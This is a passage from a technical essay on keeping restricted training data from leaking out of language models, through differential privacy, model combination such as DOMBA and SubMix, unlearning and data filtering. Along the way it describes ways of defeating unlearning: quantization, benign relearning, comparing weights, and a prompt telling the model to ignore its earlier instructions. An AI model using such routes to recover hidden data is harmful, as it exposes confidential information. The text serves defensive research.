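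Their own method removes repeated sentences and blanks out the secrets it finds. It then uses a second, more cautious rule to choose which sentences are safe for ordinary training, and trains on the rest with DP-SGD. If the first rule misses a share $\gamma$ of secrets, the protection for a randomly chosen secret improves from $\varepsilon$ to

$$\ln\left(1 + \gamma(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\right)$$

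If the rule misses one secret in ten, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 becomes about 0.16, but an $\varepsilon$ of 8 only falls to 5.7. This improvement is an average over secrets, and any secret the rule missed still has the original $\varepsilon$.

For security labels, the value of this approach depends on how finely people mark their documents. If a classified report has a marking on each paragraph, an agency can delete the secret paragraphs and train on the rest. If a company labels each personnel file as a whole, removing the marked text removes the entire file. The model is then trained only on public data, so it satisfies noninterference but learns nothing from the personnel files.

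### What private training costs today

*VaultGemma* is the clearest test of training with differential privacy from the start. Google trained this one-billion-parameter model on the same data mixture as its Gemma 2 models and released the weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, with a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the unit of privacy. To reach this guarantee, Google trained for 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences.

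The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests, with scores from an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 for comparison.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

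Google says the differentially private model is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. But it found no memorized text when it prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, while every ordinary Gemma model it compared had some.

The guarantee is weak for a security label because its unit is a single sequence. One long document fills several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Google counts each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate unit, so the group rule gives seven copies an $\varepsilon$ of 14. For 13 sequences, or roughly 10,000 words, the general conversion gives $\varepsilon = 26$ and a $\delta$ above 1, which guarantees nothing. A calculation based on the actual training noise might give a tighter bound, but a department's files would fill far more than 13 sequences.

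Scale alone doesn't remove the drawbacks of differential privacy. McKenna and colleagues found that, for a training run of $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion under ordinary scaling laws. With data from 100 million individuals and $\varepsilon = 1$, extra computing power helped little once the model had 114 million parameters.

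Fine-tuning a public model privately takes less compute and is closer to what the company would do. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained adapters for a six-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with 512-token sequences as the privacy unit. They had the models write articles on topics from the training set and measured the share of claims that the original articles supported.

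| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |

The AI topics were mostly too recent for the base model to know about, so they better show what it learned from fine-tuning. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the private model did no better on them than the base model, which had never seen the articles. A company with results like these would have accepted some leakage for hardly any gain in knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private models learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and that they made false statements where they lacked the facts. Perplexity was a poor measure of this problem, because the private models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model while making fewer correct claims.

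Results may be better on tasks such as learning a format or a style, which don't depend on rare facts. *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) proposes fine-tuning only selected parts of a model to improve accuracy, but still describes the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial.

Ertan and colleagues achieve a form of zero leakage. They draw 128 random subsets from a pool of records, with each record in exactly half of them, and secretly choose one as the training set. At each step, the program picks a random direction and checks, for each subset, whether moving forward or backward along it would reduce the loss. In their most accurate zero-leakage version, the update follows the majority of the subsets, so it is the same whichever subset is the secret one. Accuracy stayed within two points of a comparable non-private method on tests of sentiment and reading comprehension.

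This guarantee hides which subset of the pool the program chose, but not the pool itself, because every step uses all the records in it. If the pool consists of personnel files, the weights can still depend on what those files have in common, and Charlie could learn it.

### Is private training an acceptable declassification?

Wutschitz and colleagues suggest that once an organisation has agreed on a safe $\varepsilon$ for its purpose, it can treat differentially private training as a declassification and give the weights a less restrictive label than the data. This has an advantage over releasing an ordinary model, because the bound survives post-processing and so covers every question anyone might ask the model. The conditions are demanding. Contributors must be independent, and an organisation that has used up its privacy budget can't use the old data to update the model.

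The argument works well for a hospital network that trains on a million unrelated patients' records with the patient as the privacy unit and a small $\varepsilon$. The confidentiality rules here protect each patient, and the network wants to share the general medical patterns.

Differential privacy works much less well for the personnel files. No single file has much effect on the typical salary of a senior engineer, so a model with a strict record-level guarantee can still learn that figure and reveal it to Charlie. Differential privacy permits this by design, but the company's label was meant to keep the pay scale from him as well as individual salaries. An official would have to decide separately that the domain's general patterns are fit for release, and $\varepsilon$ doesn't help with that decision.

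Others reject differential privacy as a substitute for noninterference. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, call access control "a zero-sum game" and consider probabilistic solutions such as differential privacy unsatisfactory. Bhatt and colleagues also insist on deterministic checks, objecting that private training still leaks information, that useful models often need a large $\varepsilon$, and that the method becomes unworkable when it must protect a large group of related records.

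The objection to any probabilistic leak is too strong as a general principle. Organisations already rely on passwords that an attacker has a tiny chance of guessing. A domain-level $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 could raise Charlie's certainty from 50% to at most 50.025%, and few companies would refuse to release a model for that reason. But such a model would have learned almost nothing from the domain, so there would be little reason to train on the domain's data. The objections about the size of $\varepsilon$ and about groups are much harder to answer, and both the domain arithmetic and the fine-tuning results support them.

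Deterministic checks protect data only if it is labeled correctly. If someone saves a salary memo in the public folder by mistake, the memo passes the access check, it counts as low data under noninterference, and the model may repeat it to anyone. Training on the public files with record-level differential privacy would limit the memo's influence, as long as it appeared only once. A company could therefore use labels to decide which files go into each model, and use differentially private training to reduce the damage from an occasional wrong label, if it can accept the loss of accuracy.

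## Can the influence of restricted data be limited when the model answers?

Differentially private training weakens what a model learns from restricted files for every user, including those allowed to read them. A company that keeps its models on its own server and shows users only answers can instead train several ordinary models on different parts of the data and limit how much any one of them can influence answers to users without clearance.

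### Noninterference with some slack

Tiwari and colleagues call their relaxed definition ε-noninterference. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that agree on every domain a user may draw on, and let $P_D(O)$ be the probability that a system trained on $D$ gives that user an answer in the set $O$. For every query and every $O$, the definition requires

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P_D(O)}{P_{D'}(O)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

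With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is strict noninterference. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, replacing all the personnel files could change the probability of any answer to Charlie by at most about a tenth.

The formula looks like differential privacy, but it covers whole domains at once and restricts only answers to users who lack access. For the question about parental leave, Charlie's chance of getting a correct answer could rise only from 1% to about 1.1%, while Bob's could rise to 90%. Tiwari and colleagues leave the design of such a system to future work.

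### Private prediction

The closest existing methods come from private prediction. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) defines this for models that people can query but not inspect. The definition requires the full sequence of questions and answers to be differentially private. The paper's basic method splits the training data into separate parts, trains an ordinary model on each and combines their predictions with some randomness. Each training example is in only one part, so with 100 models it can change at most one vote in 100.

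PATE, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed for classification, adds noise to such a vote and uses the results to train a separate "student" model on public data. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) describes a later version that incurs less privacy loss when the models agree and gives no answer when the vote is close. Voting suits tasks with a few possible answers better than text generation, where a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

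*Submix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to language models. SubMix splits the private text into parts, keeping all of each user's text in the same part. For each part, it fine-tunes two copies of a public model, one on each half of the text. If the two copies predict similar next tokens, neither prediction is likely to depend on one person's secret, so SubMix gives them more weight. If they differ, it gives more weight to the public model. It also calculates how much the final prediction would change without each part and subtracts this from that part's privacy budget. Once any part's budget runs out, SubMix uses only the public model.

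On Wikipedia text, SubMix reached a perplexity of 26.9 over 1,024 tokens, compared with 37.5 for the public model and 20.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. A noisy vote like PATE's did no better than the public model even for a single token.

SubMix assigns users to parts at random. The company could make each domain a part instead, but the two halves of the personnel files would share many secrets, and two models that had learned the same secret would both predict it. The budget would still limit the leak, because it measures the effect of removing the whole part, but it would soon run out. The guarantee also covers only one missing part at a time, but Charlie lacks access to two domains.

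### Comparison with a model that never saw the work

Copyright researchers found a way to combine models without adding noise. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" model that had no access to a given protected work $C$. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every protected work, prompt $x$ and output $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^k \, \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

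If the safe model would write a passage with probability one in a trillion and $k = 10$, then $p$ can write it with probability at most about one in a billion.

To build such a model, they split the data so that each work is in only one half, and train models $q_1$ and $q_2$ on the two halves. For any work, at least one of the two is then safe. The combined model uses the smaller of their probabilities:

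$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

The smaller values usually add up to less than 1, so the rule divides them by their sum, $Z(x)$. No output can then be more than $1/Z(x)$ times as likely as it is under the safe model, so $k$ is at most $\log_2(1/Z(x))$ for that prompt.

Suppose the company trains one model on the personnel files and another on the engineering files. Charlie asks the combined system to continue "On Friday the managers discussed the", and only the personnel files mention layoffs. Assume only three words can come next.

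| Next word | Personnel model | Engineering model | Smaller value | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layoffs | 64% | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| budget | 32% | 64% | 32% | 80% |
| schedule | 4% | 32% | 4% | 10% |

The smaller values add up to 40%, so the rule divides each by 0.4, which gives "layoffs" a probability of 10%. An ordinary average would give it 34%, so the minimum rule hides the secret much better. But 10% is still 2.5 times the engineering model's probability, the most the bound allows.

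Charlie can also learn from the words that become less likely. If the personnel files had not mentioned layoffs, the personnel model might have given the same probabilities as the engineering model, and "schedule" would have had a 32% chance instead of 10%. Near access-freeness doesn't limit this drop, because leaving a word out can't infringe copyright. ε-noninterference does limit it, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 3.2$ (about 1.16) for this one word. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that leaking a few bits could be a serious privacy violation even when it is harmless for copyright.

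Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, showed that the rescaling step can make a secret likely again. Suppose the personnel model gives "layoffs" 98% and the other words 1% each. The smaller values are then 4%, 1% and 1%, and rescaling raises "layoffs" to 67%. In Cohen's extreme case, one model contains a lookup table that returns a protected work whenever the prompt describes its ideas. Every other output then has a minimum of zero, so the combined model returns the work with certainty, however low its probability under the other model. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because $Z$ is tiny for that prompt and the bound on $k$ is therefore huge, but it does mean that the rule gives the weakest protection to material that one model has heavily memorized.

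### DOMBA

*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) is a similar method designed for access control. It assigns each access level to one of two groups and trains a model on each group. To serve users authorised for a level, it takes a copy of the model that was not trained on that level's documents and fine-tunes it on them. For Bob, both models would then have trained on the personnel files, so the minimum would no longer suppress the files' contents. Segal and colleagues did not test the method for users with several access rights.

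For each of the two models, DOMBA divides each token's probability by the geometric mean of all the probabilities the model gives at that point, which yields the token's relative probability. It then takes the minimum or harmonic mean of each token's two relative probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the table above, both models have the same geometric mean, about 20%, so DOMBA gives the same final probabilities. When the personnel model gives "layoffs" 98%, its geometric mean is only 4.6%. Dividing by this smaller mean raises its relative probabilities for the other two words, so the minimum no longer suppresses them as much. "Layoffs" ends up at 31% instead of 67%, still far above the engineering model's 4%.

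Segal and colleagues measure leakage by token exposure, the ratio between a token's relative probabilities under two models. Let $r_1(t)$ and $r_2(t)$ be the relative probabilities of token $t$ in the two trained models, and let $G$ be the geometric mean, over the whole vocabulary, of the larger of $r_1(t)/r_2(t)$ and $r_2(t)/r_1(t)$. They prove that with the minimum rule, no token's exposure over either model exceeds

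$$\sqrt{G}$$

In the first example, the models differ by factors of 16, 2 and 8, so $G$ is about 6.3 and the bound is about 2.5. With the personnel model alone, the factor for "layoffs" would be 16. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and two similar models should assign nearly the same probabilities to most of them. $G$ can then stay close to 1 even if the models differ greatly on one secret word, and the bound applies to that word too. No other way of combining the models can guarantee a lower maximum. The harmonic mean at most doubles the bound.

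This bound depends on how much the two models disagree after each prompt, whereas the company sets $\varepsilon$ in advance.

Segal and colleagues tested DOMBA on 10,829 recipes, with 10 types of dish as access levels, and 22,742 reviews of 50 films, with each film as a level. They used a 117-million-parameter model from 2018 trained on books, because a newer model's training data might already include the "secret" ingredients and cast members. The table gives perplexity on documents a user is allowed to read, where lower is better, and the AUC of an attack designed to tell real secrets from false ones.

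| Method | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attack AUC, recipes | Attack AUC, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all data | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A separate model per level | 27.9 | 54.2 | not tested | not tested |
| SubMix | 25.4 | 48.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA was nearly as accurate as the unprotected model and leaked much less. Its highest observed exposure was 4.69, compared with about 13 billion for simply averaging the two models' probabilities. The comparison with SubMix is less convincing because it used SubMix with only two parts, while Ginart and colleagues found that about 16 usually worked best.

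An AUC of 0.62 still shows some leakage. The evaluation also included a random seven-word phrase planted 30 times in each level's data. In the film test, the unprotected model typically ranked the phrase above all but about 1 in 270 million phrases of the same length. DOMBA typically ranked it in the top 18%, while a model that had learned nothing about it would rank it around the middle. That makes extraction impractical, but the restricted data still had a measurable effect.

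### When both models have learned the secret

Suppose a manager forwards the layoff plan to the engineering team, and both models now give "layoffs" a probability of 64%. The minimum is also 64%, so the combined model can reveal the plan to Charlie, who may read neither set of files. Combining models by agreement treats whatever both have learned as safe, but both can learn a secret shared only among people with more access than Charlie.

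DOMBA therefore needs access levels that can be divided into at least two groups, with no secret shared between groups. Segal and colleagues expect most organisations to meet this condition because their documents cover diverse topics, but they did not test it. A company where finance, legal and personnel staff all write about the same reorganisation seems unlikely to meet it, since a few shared projects could force every department into one group.

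Vyas and colleagues offer a more general solution. If a work appears in at most $m$ records, splitting the data into $m+1$ parts and training a model on each guarantees that at least one model never saw the work, and the rule can take the minimum over all the models. A plan mentioned in 30 records could need 31 models, each trained on a small share of the data. Someone also has to know where the secret appears. Cohen considers removing all such overlaps feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and hopeless for pretraining-scale data.

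### Long answers and repeated questions

A per-token bound loosens quickly over a whole answer. In a test with two 350-million-parameter models, Vyas and colleagues found an average $k$ of about 0.23 bits per token. Over 100 tokens that adds up to 23 bits, so an output can be about 7 million times as likely as under the safe model. Even then, the model is very unlikely to copy a 100-token passage, because the safe model would write those exact tokens with a probability of roughly 1 in $2^{320}$. The bound gives much less protection if the secret is a yes-or-no fact that Charlie can infer from many different wordings.

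Rules applied one token at a time can also miss a passage that builds up gradually. The method in *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) instead keeps the whole text so far about equally likely under both models. In the paper's examples, the token-by-token rule reproduced substantially more memorized text than this method did. But balancing each answer separately doesn't limit what Charlie can learn by asking again.

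Cohen proved that a model can meet the near access-free bound for any fixed $k$ above zero and still reveal its entire training set over many questions. Suppose the safe model answers every question with a fair coin flip, and the real model gives the correct bit of a secret 53.6% of the time. This satisfies the bound with $k = 0.1$. A user who asks the same question 1,750 times and takes the majority answer will get the correct bit about 99.9% of the time, and can then repeat the process for the next bit.

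ε-noninterference has the same weakness if it limits each answer separately. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per answer, 50 answers allow a total of 5, enough to raise Charlie's certainty about a yes-or-no secret from 50% to 99.3%. Even this total assumes that the bound holds for the particular models the company trained, and not only on average over seeds.

A system can set a total privacy budget, but it must then limit how much it uses the private data. PMixED, another private-prediction method, moves each private model's prediction towards a public model's, and must move it further if the same budget has to cover more tokens. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found that PMixED kept at most 56% of the benefit of fine-tuning, and only 1% to 3% when the budget had to cover a million tokens.

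Their own method kept 98% of the benefit available to it at every length they tested. Like the PACZero training method, it hides only which of 128 overlapping subsets of the private data is the real one. It trains a model on each subset and adds noise only where the models disagree, so a secret they agree on can be revealed without any noise. After a million tokens, an attacker could correctly guess whether a record was in the real subset at most 51.08% of the time. But when the researchers made models memorize a planted phrase, the system produced the phrase about equally often whether or not the chosen model had memorized it.

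DOMBA has no total budget, so its bound doesn't limit what Charlie can learn over a long conversation.

### If the user obtains the weights

These guarantees cover only the model's answers, so they fail if Charlie gets the weights. With a copy of the personnel model, he would see that it gives "layoffs" a probability of 64%, because neither the minimum rule nor the budget would apply. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could store its whole training set in its weights and still satisfy their definition, as long as its outputs stayed within the bound. The company must also stop users from querying the separate models or reading their probabilities through a debugging tool.

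One way to release weights is to train a student model only on public prompts and the protected system's answers, as PATE does. Any limit on the total leakage from those answers then also applies to the student's weights. Segal and colleagues suggest training a student for DOMBA to avoid running two models. But DOMBA doesn't limit the total leakage from the many answers needed for training, so its student's weights would have no such guarantee.

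## Can unlearning restore separation after training?

The methods so far limit restricted data before training, during training or when the model answers. Suppose the company used none of them and fine-tuned one model on all its files. The weights now carry the label {engineering, personnel}, and the company wants to give them to Charlie. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on chosen data. If the company could make the model unlearn both restricted domains completely, it could relabel the weights as public.

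For the averaging version of the toy model, this takes one line of arithmetic. The low records are 2 and 4 and the high record is 9, so the weight is their mean, 5. The company knows the high record, so it computes $(3 \times 5 - 9)/2 = 3$, the weight that training on the low records alone would have produced.

Step-by-step training is harder to undo. In the two-step example, the personnel record added 2 to the weight in the first step, and the final weight was 2.32. If the company had logged that update and now subtracted it, the weight would be 0.32, but training without the record would have given 0.72. Subtraction removes too much because the second step started from a larger weight and had already cancelled part of the record's effect. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason why unlearning is difficult. For a large network, no one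 has an efficient way to calculate what a single record contributed.

### The counterfactual model as the goal

Let $A(L,H)$ again be the weights trained on low and high data, $A(L)$ the counterfactual model's weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Bourtoule and colleagues' definition, applied to a whole domain, requires

$$U(A(L,H)) \sim A(L)$$

where $\sim$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. If this holds for every $H$, the new weights satisfy noninterference even when Charlie holds them.

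Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, state a similar condition for a single fact. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the answer and $\theta$ the trained weights, a procedure removes the fact only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

so the weights after unlearning must carry no information about which year is correct. A model that merely declines to give the year doesn't meet this condition.

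Both definitions apply only to the new weights. If Charlie already has a copy of the old weights, unlearning can't remove it, and he can compare the two versions to recover the unlearned text, as the TRACE attack does.

### Retraining one shard

The surest way to get the counterfactual model is to train it from scratch without the restricted files. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) to reduce the computation this requires. The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing gradients between them. The system combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

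Take a million records in ten equal shards. Deleting one record means retraining on 99,999 records, while a single large model would need retraining on 999,999, as cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020) calculates. The developer can save more by dividing each shard into slices, adding them to the training one at a time and storing the weights before each addition. Retraining then resumes from the last copy that predates the deleted record. With $R$ slices, the average cost is

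$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

of the cost of retraining the whole shard. Ten slices reduce it from about 100,000 records to about 70,000, and no number of slices can save more than a third on average.

These savings shrink as the number of deletions grows. If the company deletes 30 records chosen at random, each of the ten shards has a 96% chance of losing at least one ($1 - 0.9^{30}$), so nearly all the shards' models need retraining. Accuracy can also fall because each model trains on less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. For 39 deletions from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they were only 1.36 times faster and lost about 19 points. In a later test, starting from a model pretrained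 on public data considerably reduced the loss of accuracy.

The company wants to delete the whole personnel domain, and if those 3,000 files were scattered at random, deleting them would affect every shard. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping records that are likely to need deletion together. If the company gave each label its own shard, it could delete the personnel domain by switching off one model, with no retraining. Designs with removable modules use the same principle. This works only if the rest of the system has not learned from the deleted files. For example, if the company had trained a small network on personnel files to decide which model to trust, it would have to retrain that network.

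### Certified removal

Certified removal takes much less computation than retraining, but the updated model may differ slightly from one that never saw the deleted data. Chuan Guo and colleagues introduced the method in 2019. Its parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limit how well anyone could distinguish the two models.

Their method uses a Newton step, which estimates where the minimum of the loss will move once a record is gone. In the toy model at weight 5, the gradients of the two remaining records add up to $6 + 2 = 8$. The slope of that total gradient is 4, because each record contributes 2. The Newton step moves the weight to

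$$5 - \frac{8}{4} = 3$$

The step is exact here because the toy loss is a parabola. For other losses it leaves a small error, which the developer hides by adding random noise to the loss during the original training.

The method covers linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, it extends to more complex models only if the non-linear part was trained on public data or with differential privacy. The company could therefore freeze a public language model, train a linear classifier on top of it to route staff requests, and later remove a personnel record from that classifier. It couldn't use the method on a language model whose weights were all fine-tuned. A basic Newton step uses a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, or $10^{18}$ entries for a billion weights.

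Researchers disagree about how many Newton steps it takes to remove data, even from models simpler than deep networks. Guo and colleagues concluded that one is enough, but *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that one is not enough for models with very many parameters. It also notes that the methods people use on deep networks are heuristics that don't guarantee removal.

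### Approximate unlearning in language models

Most work on language models uses such heuristics. The developer prepares a forget set, such as the personnel files, and a retain set of text the model should still handle well, and then trains further on a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retain set gets.

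Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed on the forget set, so each step makes the personnel text less likely. The loss on a token, $-\ln p$, has no upper limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of a model's usefulness, while adding a retain loss limited the damage to 18%. Negative preference optimisation, a related method, treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and trains the model to make them less likely.

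The toy model shows what can go wrong even with a retain loss. Suppose the company subtracts the high record's loss from the losses of the two low records and minimises the result:

$$(w-2)^2 + (w-4)^2 - (w-h)^2$$

The minimum is at $w = 6 - h$. With $h = 9$, the weight becomes $-3$, and the loss on the high record rises from 16 to 144. The procedure has overshot, since the counterfactual weight is 3, where the loss would be 36. Measured by loss, the model has thoroughly forgotten the record, but anyone who knows the low records and the method can still recover the secret from the weight by computing $h = 6 - (-3) = 9$.

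Representation steering changes a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from its input and passes to the next layer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains the model so that, at chosen layers, text from the forget set produces activations pointing in a random direction, while text from the retain set produces nearly the same activations as before. Later layers then receive scrambled input when the text is about the forbidden subject.

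### What the benchmarks measure

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because no other text mentions these authors, researchers can compare the result with a counterfactual model trained only on the rest. None of the methods Maini and colleagues tried was effective. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a score of 0.99 out of 1 for closeness to the counterfactual model when forgetting two authors. But this score compares the models' responses to questions and doesn't measure whether the unlearned model's weights still hold the forgotten facts.

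*MUSE* (2024) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It tests exact copying, answers to questions about the forgotten text, membership inference and performance on the retain set. The membership test compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so it penalizes making the forgotten text too unlikely as well as remembering it. This is useful for security labels because text to which a model assigns an unusually low probability can stand out as much as text it has memorized.

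WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is further from noninterference because it tests whether unlearning removed a capability, wherever the model learned it, and there is no specific set of records whose influence has to disappear. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy on them falls towards guessing while scores on general questions hold up. Researchers still use WMDP, for instance in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), but its format is easy to exploit. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

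### Removed or hidden?

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the others. Learning when one event happened shouldn't help the model guess the year of another, so if retraining also brings back the other facts, they must still have been in the weights.

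For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This held for RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. The tests had four options per question, so guessing accounts for part of that figure. If the original model scored 80%, 88% of that would be about 70%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

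The company's assistant learned the personnel files in fine-tuning, and results for unlearning fine-tuned facts were mixed. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays, made it unlearn them, and then retrained it on some of them to see whether the rest came back. Most of the accuracy returned after RMU, but the recovery rate after the other two methods was under 35%, close to what guessing would give. They tested only one such dataset. They point out that a failed recovery doesn't prove removal, because unlearning could hide each fact in a different way, and retraining on some facts might not reveal the rest.

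Zhang and colleagues found that quantization, a routine way to shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, can bring back forgotten text without any retraining. At full precision, models unlearned with methods that tried to preserve usefulness retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After quantization to 4 bits, they retained 83%.

The cause is rounding. Unlearning methods make very small changes to the weights to avoid damaging the model. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, so that 4-bit storage spaces the possible values 0.1 apart. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.33, both versions round to 0.3, and the change is lost. Larger changes survive rounding, but Zhang and colleagues found that such changes tended to damage the model. When they tried to confine the changes to the most relevant parts of the model, the results were unstable.

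A counterfactual model wouldn't regain personnel facts from rounding, because it never had any. If the company gave Charlie the unlearned weights and he compressed them to fit on his laptop, he could unintentionally undo much of the unlearning.

### Results from 2026

Later studies mostly confirm that these methods hide knowledge. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) found that a simple linear calculation on a model's activations could still recover information about the forgotten data after unlearning appeared to succeed. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning barely changed the activations in the first two-thirds of the layers and mostly altered the last stages, where the model turns its internal state into words.

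Harmless further training can also bring the knowledge back, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) gives a possible explanation. In networks trained on logical clauses, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost directly back along the path unlearning had taken. The company might therefore accidentally restore personnel facts by updating the assistant with next year's public files.

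*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes another route, in which a model no longer states a fact but can still work it out from related facts. Whether this violates noninterference depends on where the related facts come from. If they are all in public files, the counterfactual model could make the same inference, and Charlie is entitled to it. If some come from personnel files, the company's forget set was too small.

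### Distillation into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether perfectly imitating a counterfactual model would be enough for unlearning. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text and a counterfactual model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the counterfactual model's output probabilities until the two models' outputs were almost identical on both languages. When they next trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, which showed that its weights still contained Korean even though its outputs had matched.

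A new network with random starting weights, trained to copy the counterfactual model's outputs (a process called distillation), relearned Korean about as slowly as the counterfactual model itself. The researchers then replaced the counterfactual model, which developers usually don't have, with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Distilling that model into a new network also made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as after retraining on filtered data.

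To save computing power, they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model, made by shrinking its weights and adding noise. More damage made the result more robust but took longer to repair. The strongest version matched the robustness of retraining with 60–80% of the computation, and they needed to label only 0.01% of the training data. On WMDP, with a two-billion-parameter model and very little distillation data, the method slowed relearning but reduced scores on general questions by nearly 5%.

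*DUET* (2026) found a similar benefit with a model prompted to avoid Harry Potter. The table gives scores on questions about the books before and after a second prompt to ignore earlier instructions.

| Model | Normal score | Score after the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| Original model with the avoiding prompt | 4.5 | 37.6 |
| New model distilled from the prompted one | 6.0 | 7.3 |

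Distillation helps because it trains a new network on public prompts, so the high data can reach that network only through its teacher's outputs, as with PATE's student model. PATE guarantees a limit on what those outputs leak, but ordinary unlearning does not. One teacher unlearned with RMU still had 6.8% accuracy on the arithmetic it was supposed to forget, and its student was less robust than students of teachers that had unlearned better. A student that starts from a damaged copy of the old weights can also leak high data through the old values that remain.

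### Filtering before training

O'Brien and colleagues tested keeping the data out from the start instead of unlearning it later. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small classifier was then used to select which of these to remove. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of documents. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models performed as well on unrelated subjects as one trained on unfiltered data.

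The filtered models still did poorly on the biology questions after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after training, generally failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one of the strongest of these safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

The filtered models may still have contained some information on the subject, because the filter worked by topic and could miss documents, and the researchers judged success by test scores. A company with labeled files has an easier task, because it can exclude every file marked {personnel} without guessing its topic. If the labels are right, its model then satisfies noninterference exactly, even if it could quickly learn personnel facts from text someone gave it later.

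Filtered models could also answer questions about the removed topic when the prompt included a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a weakness in models anyone can download, but note that it could be useful on a controlled service, where the provider could give trusted users access to a restricted database. The company could likewise give Bob access to the personnel files through such a service and keep the weights public.

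### When could the label come down?

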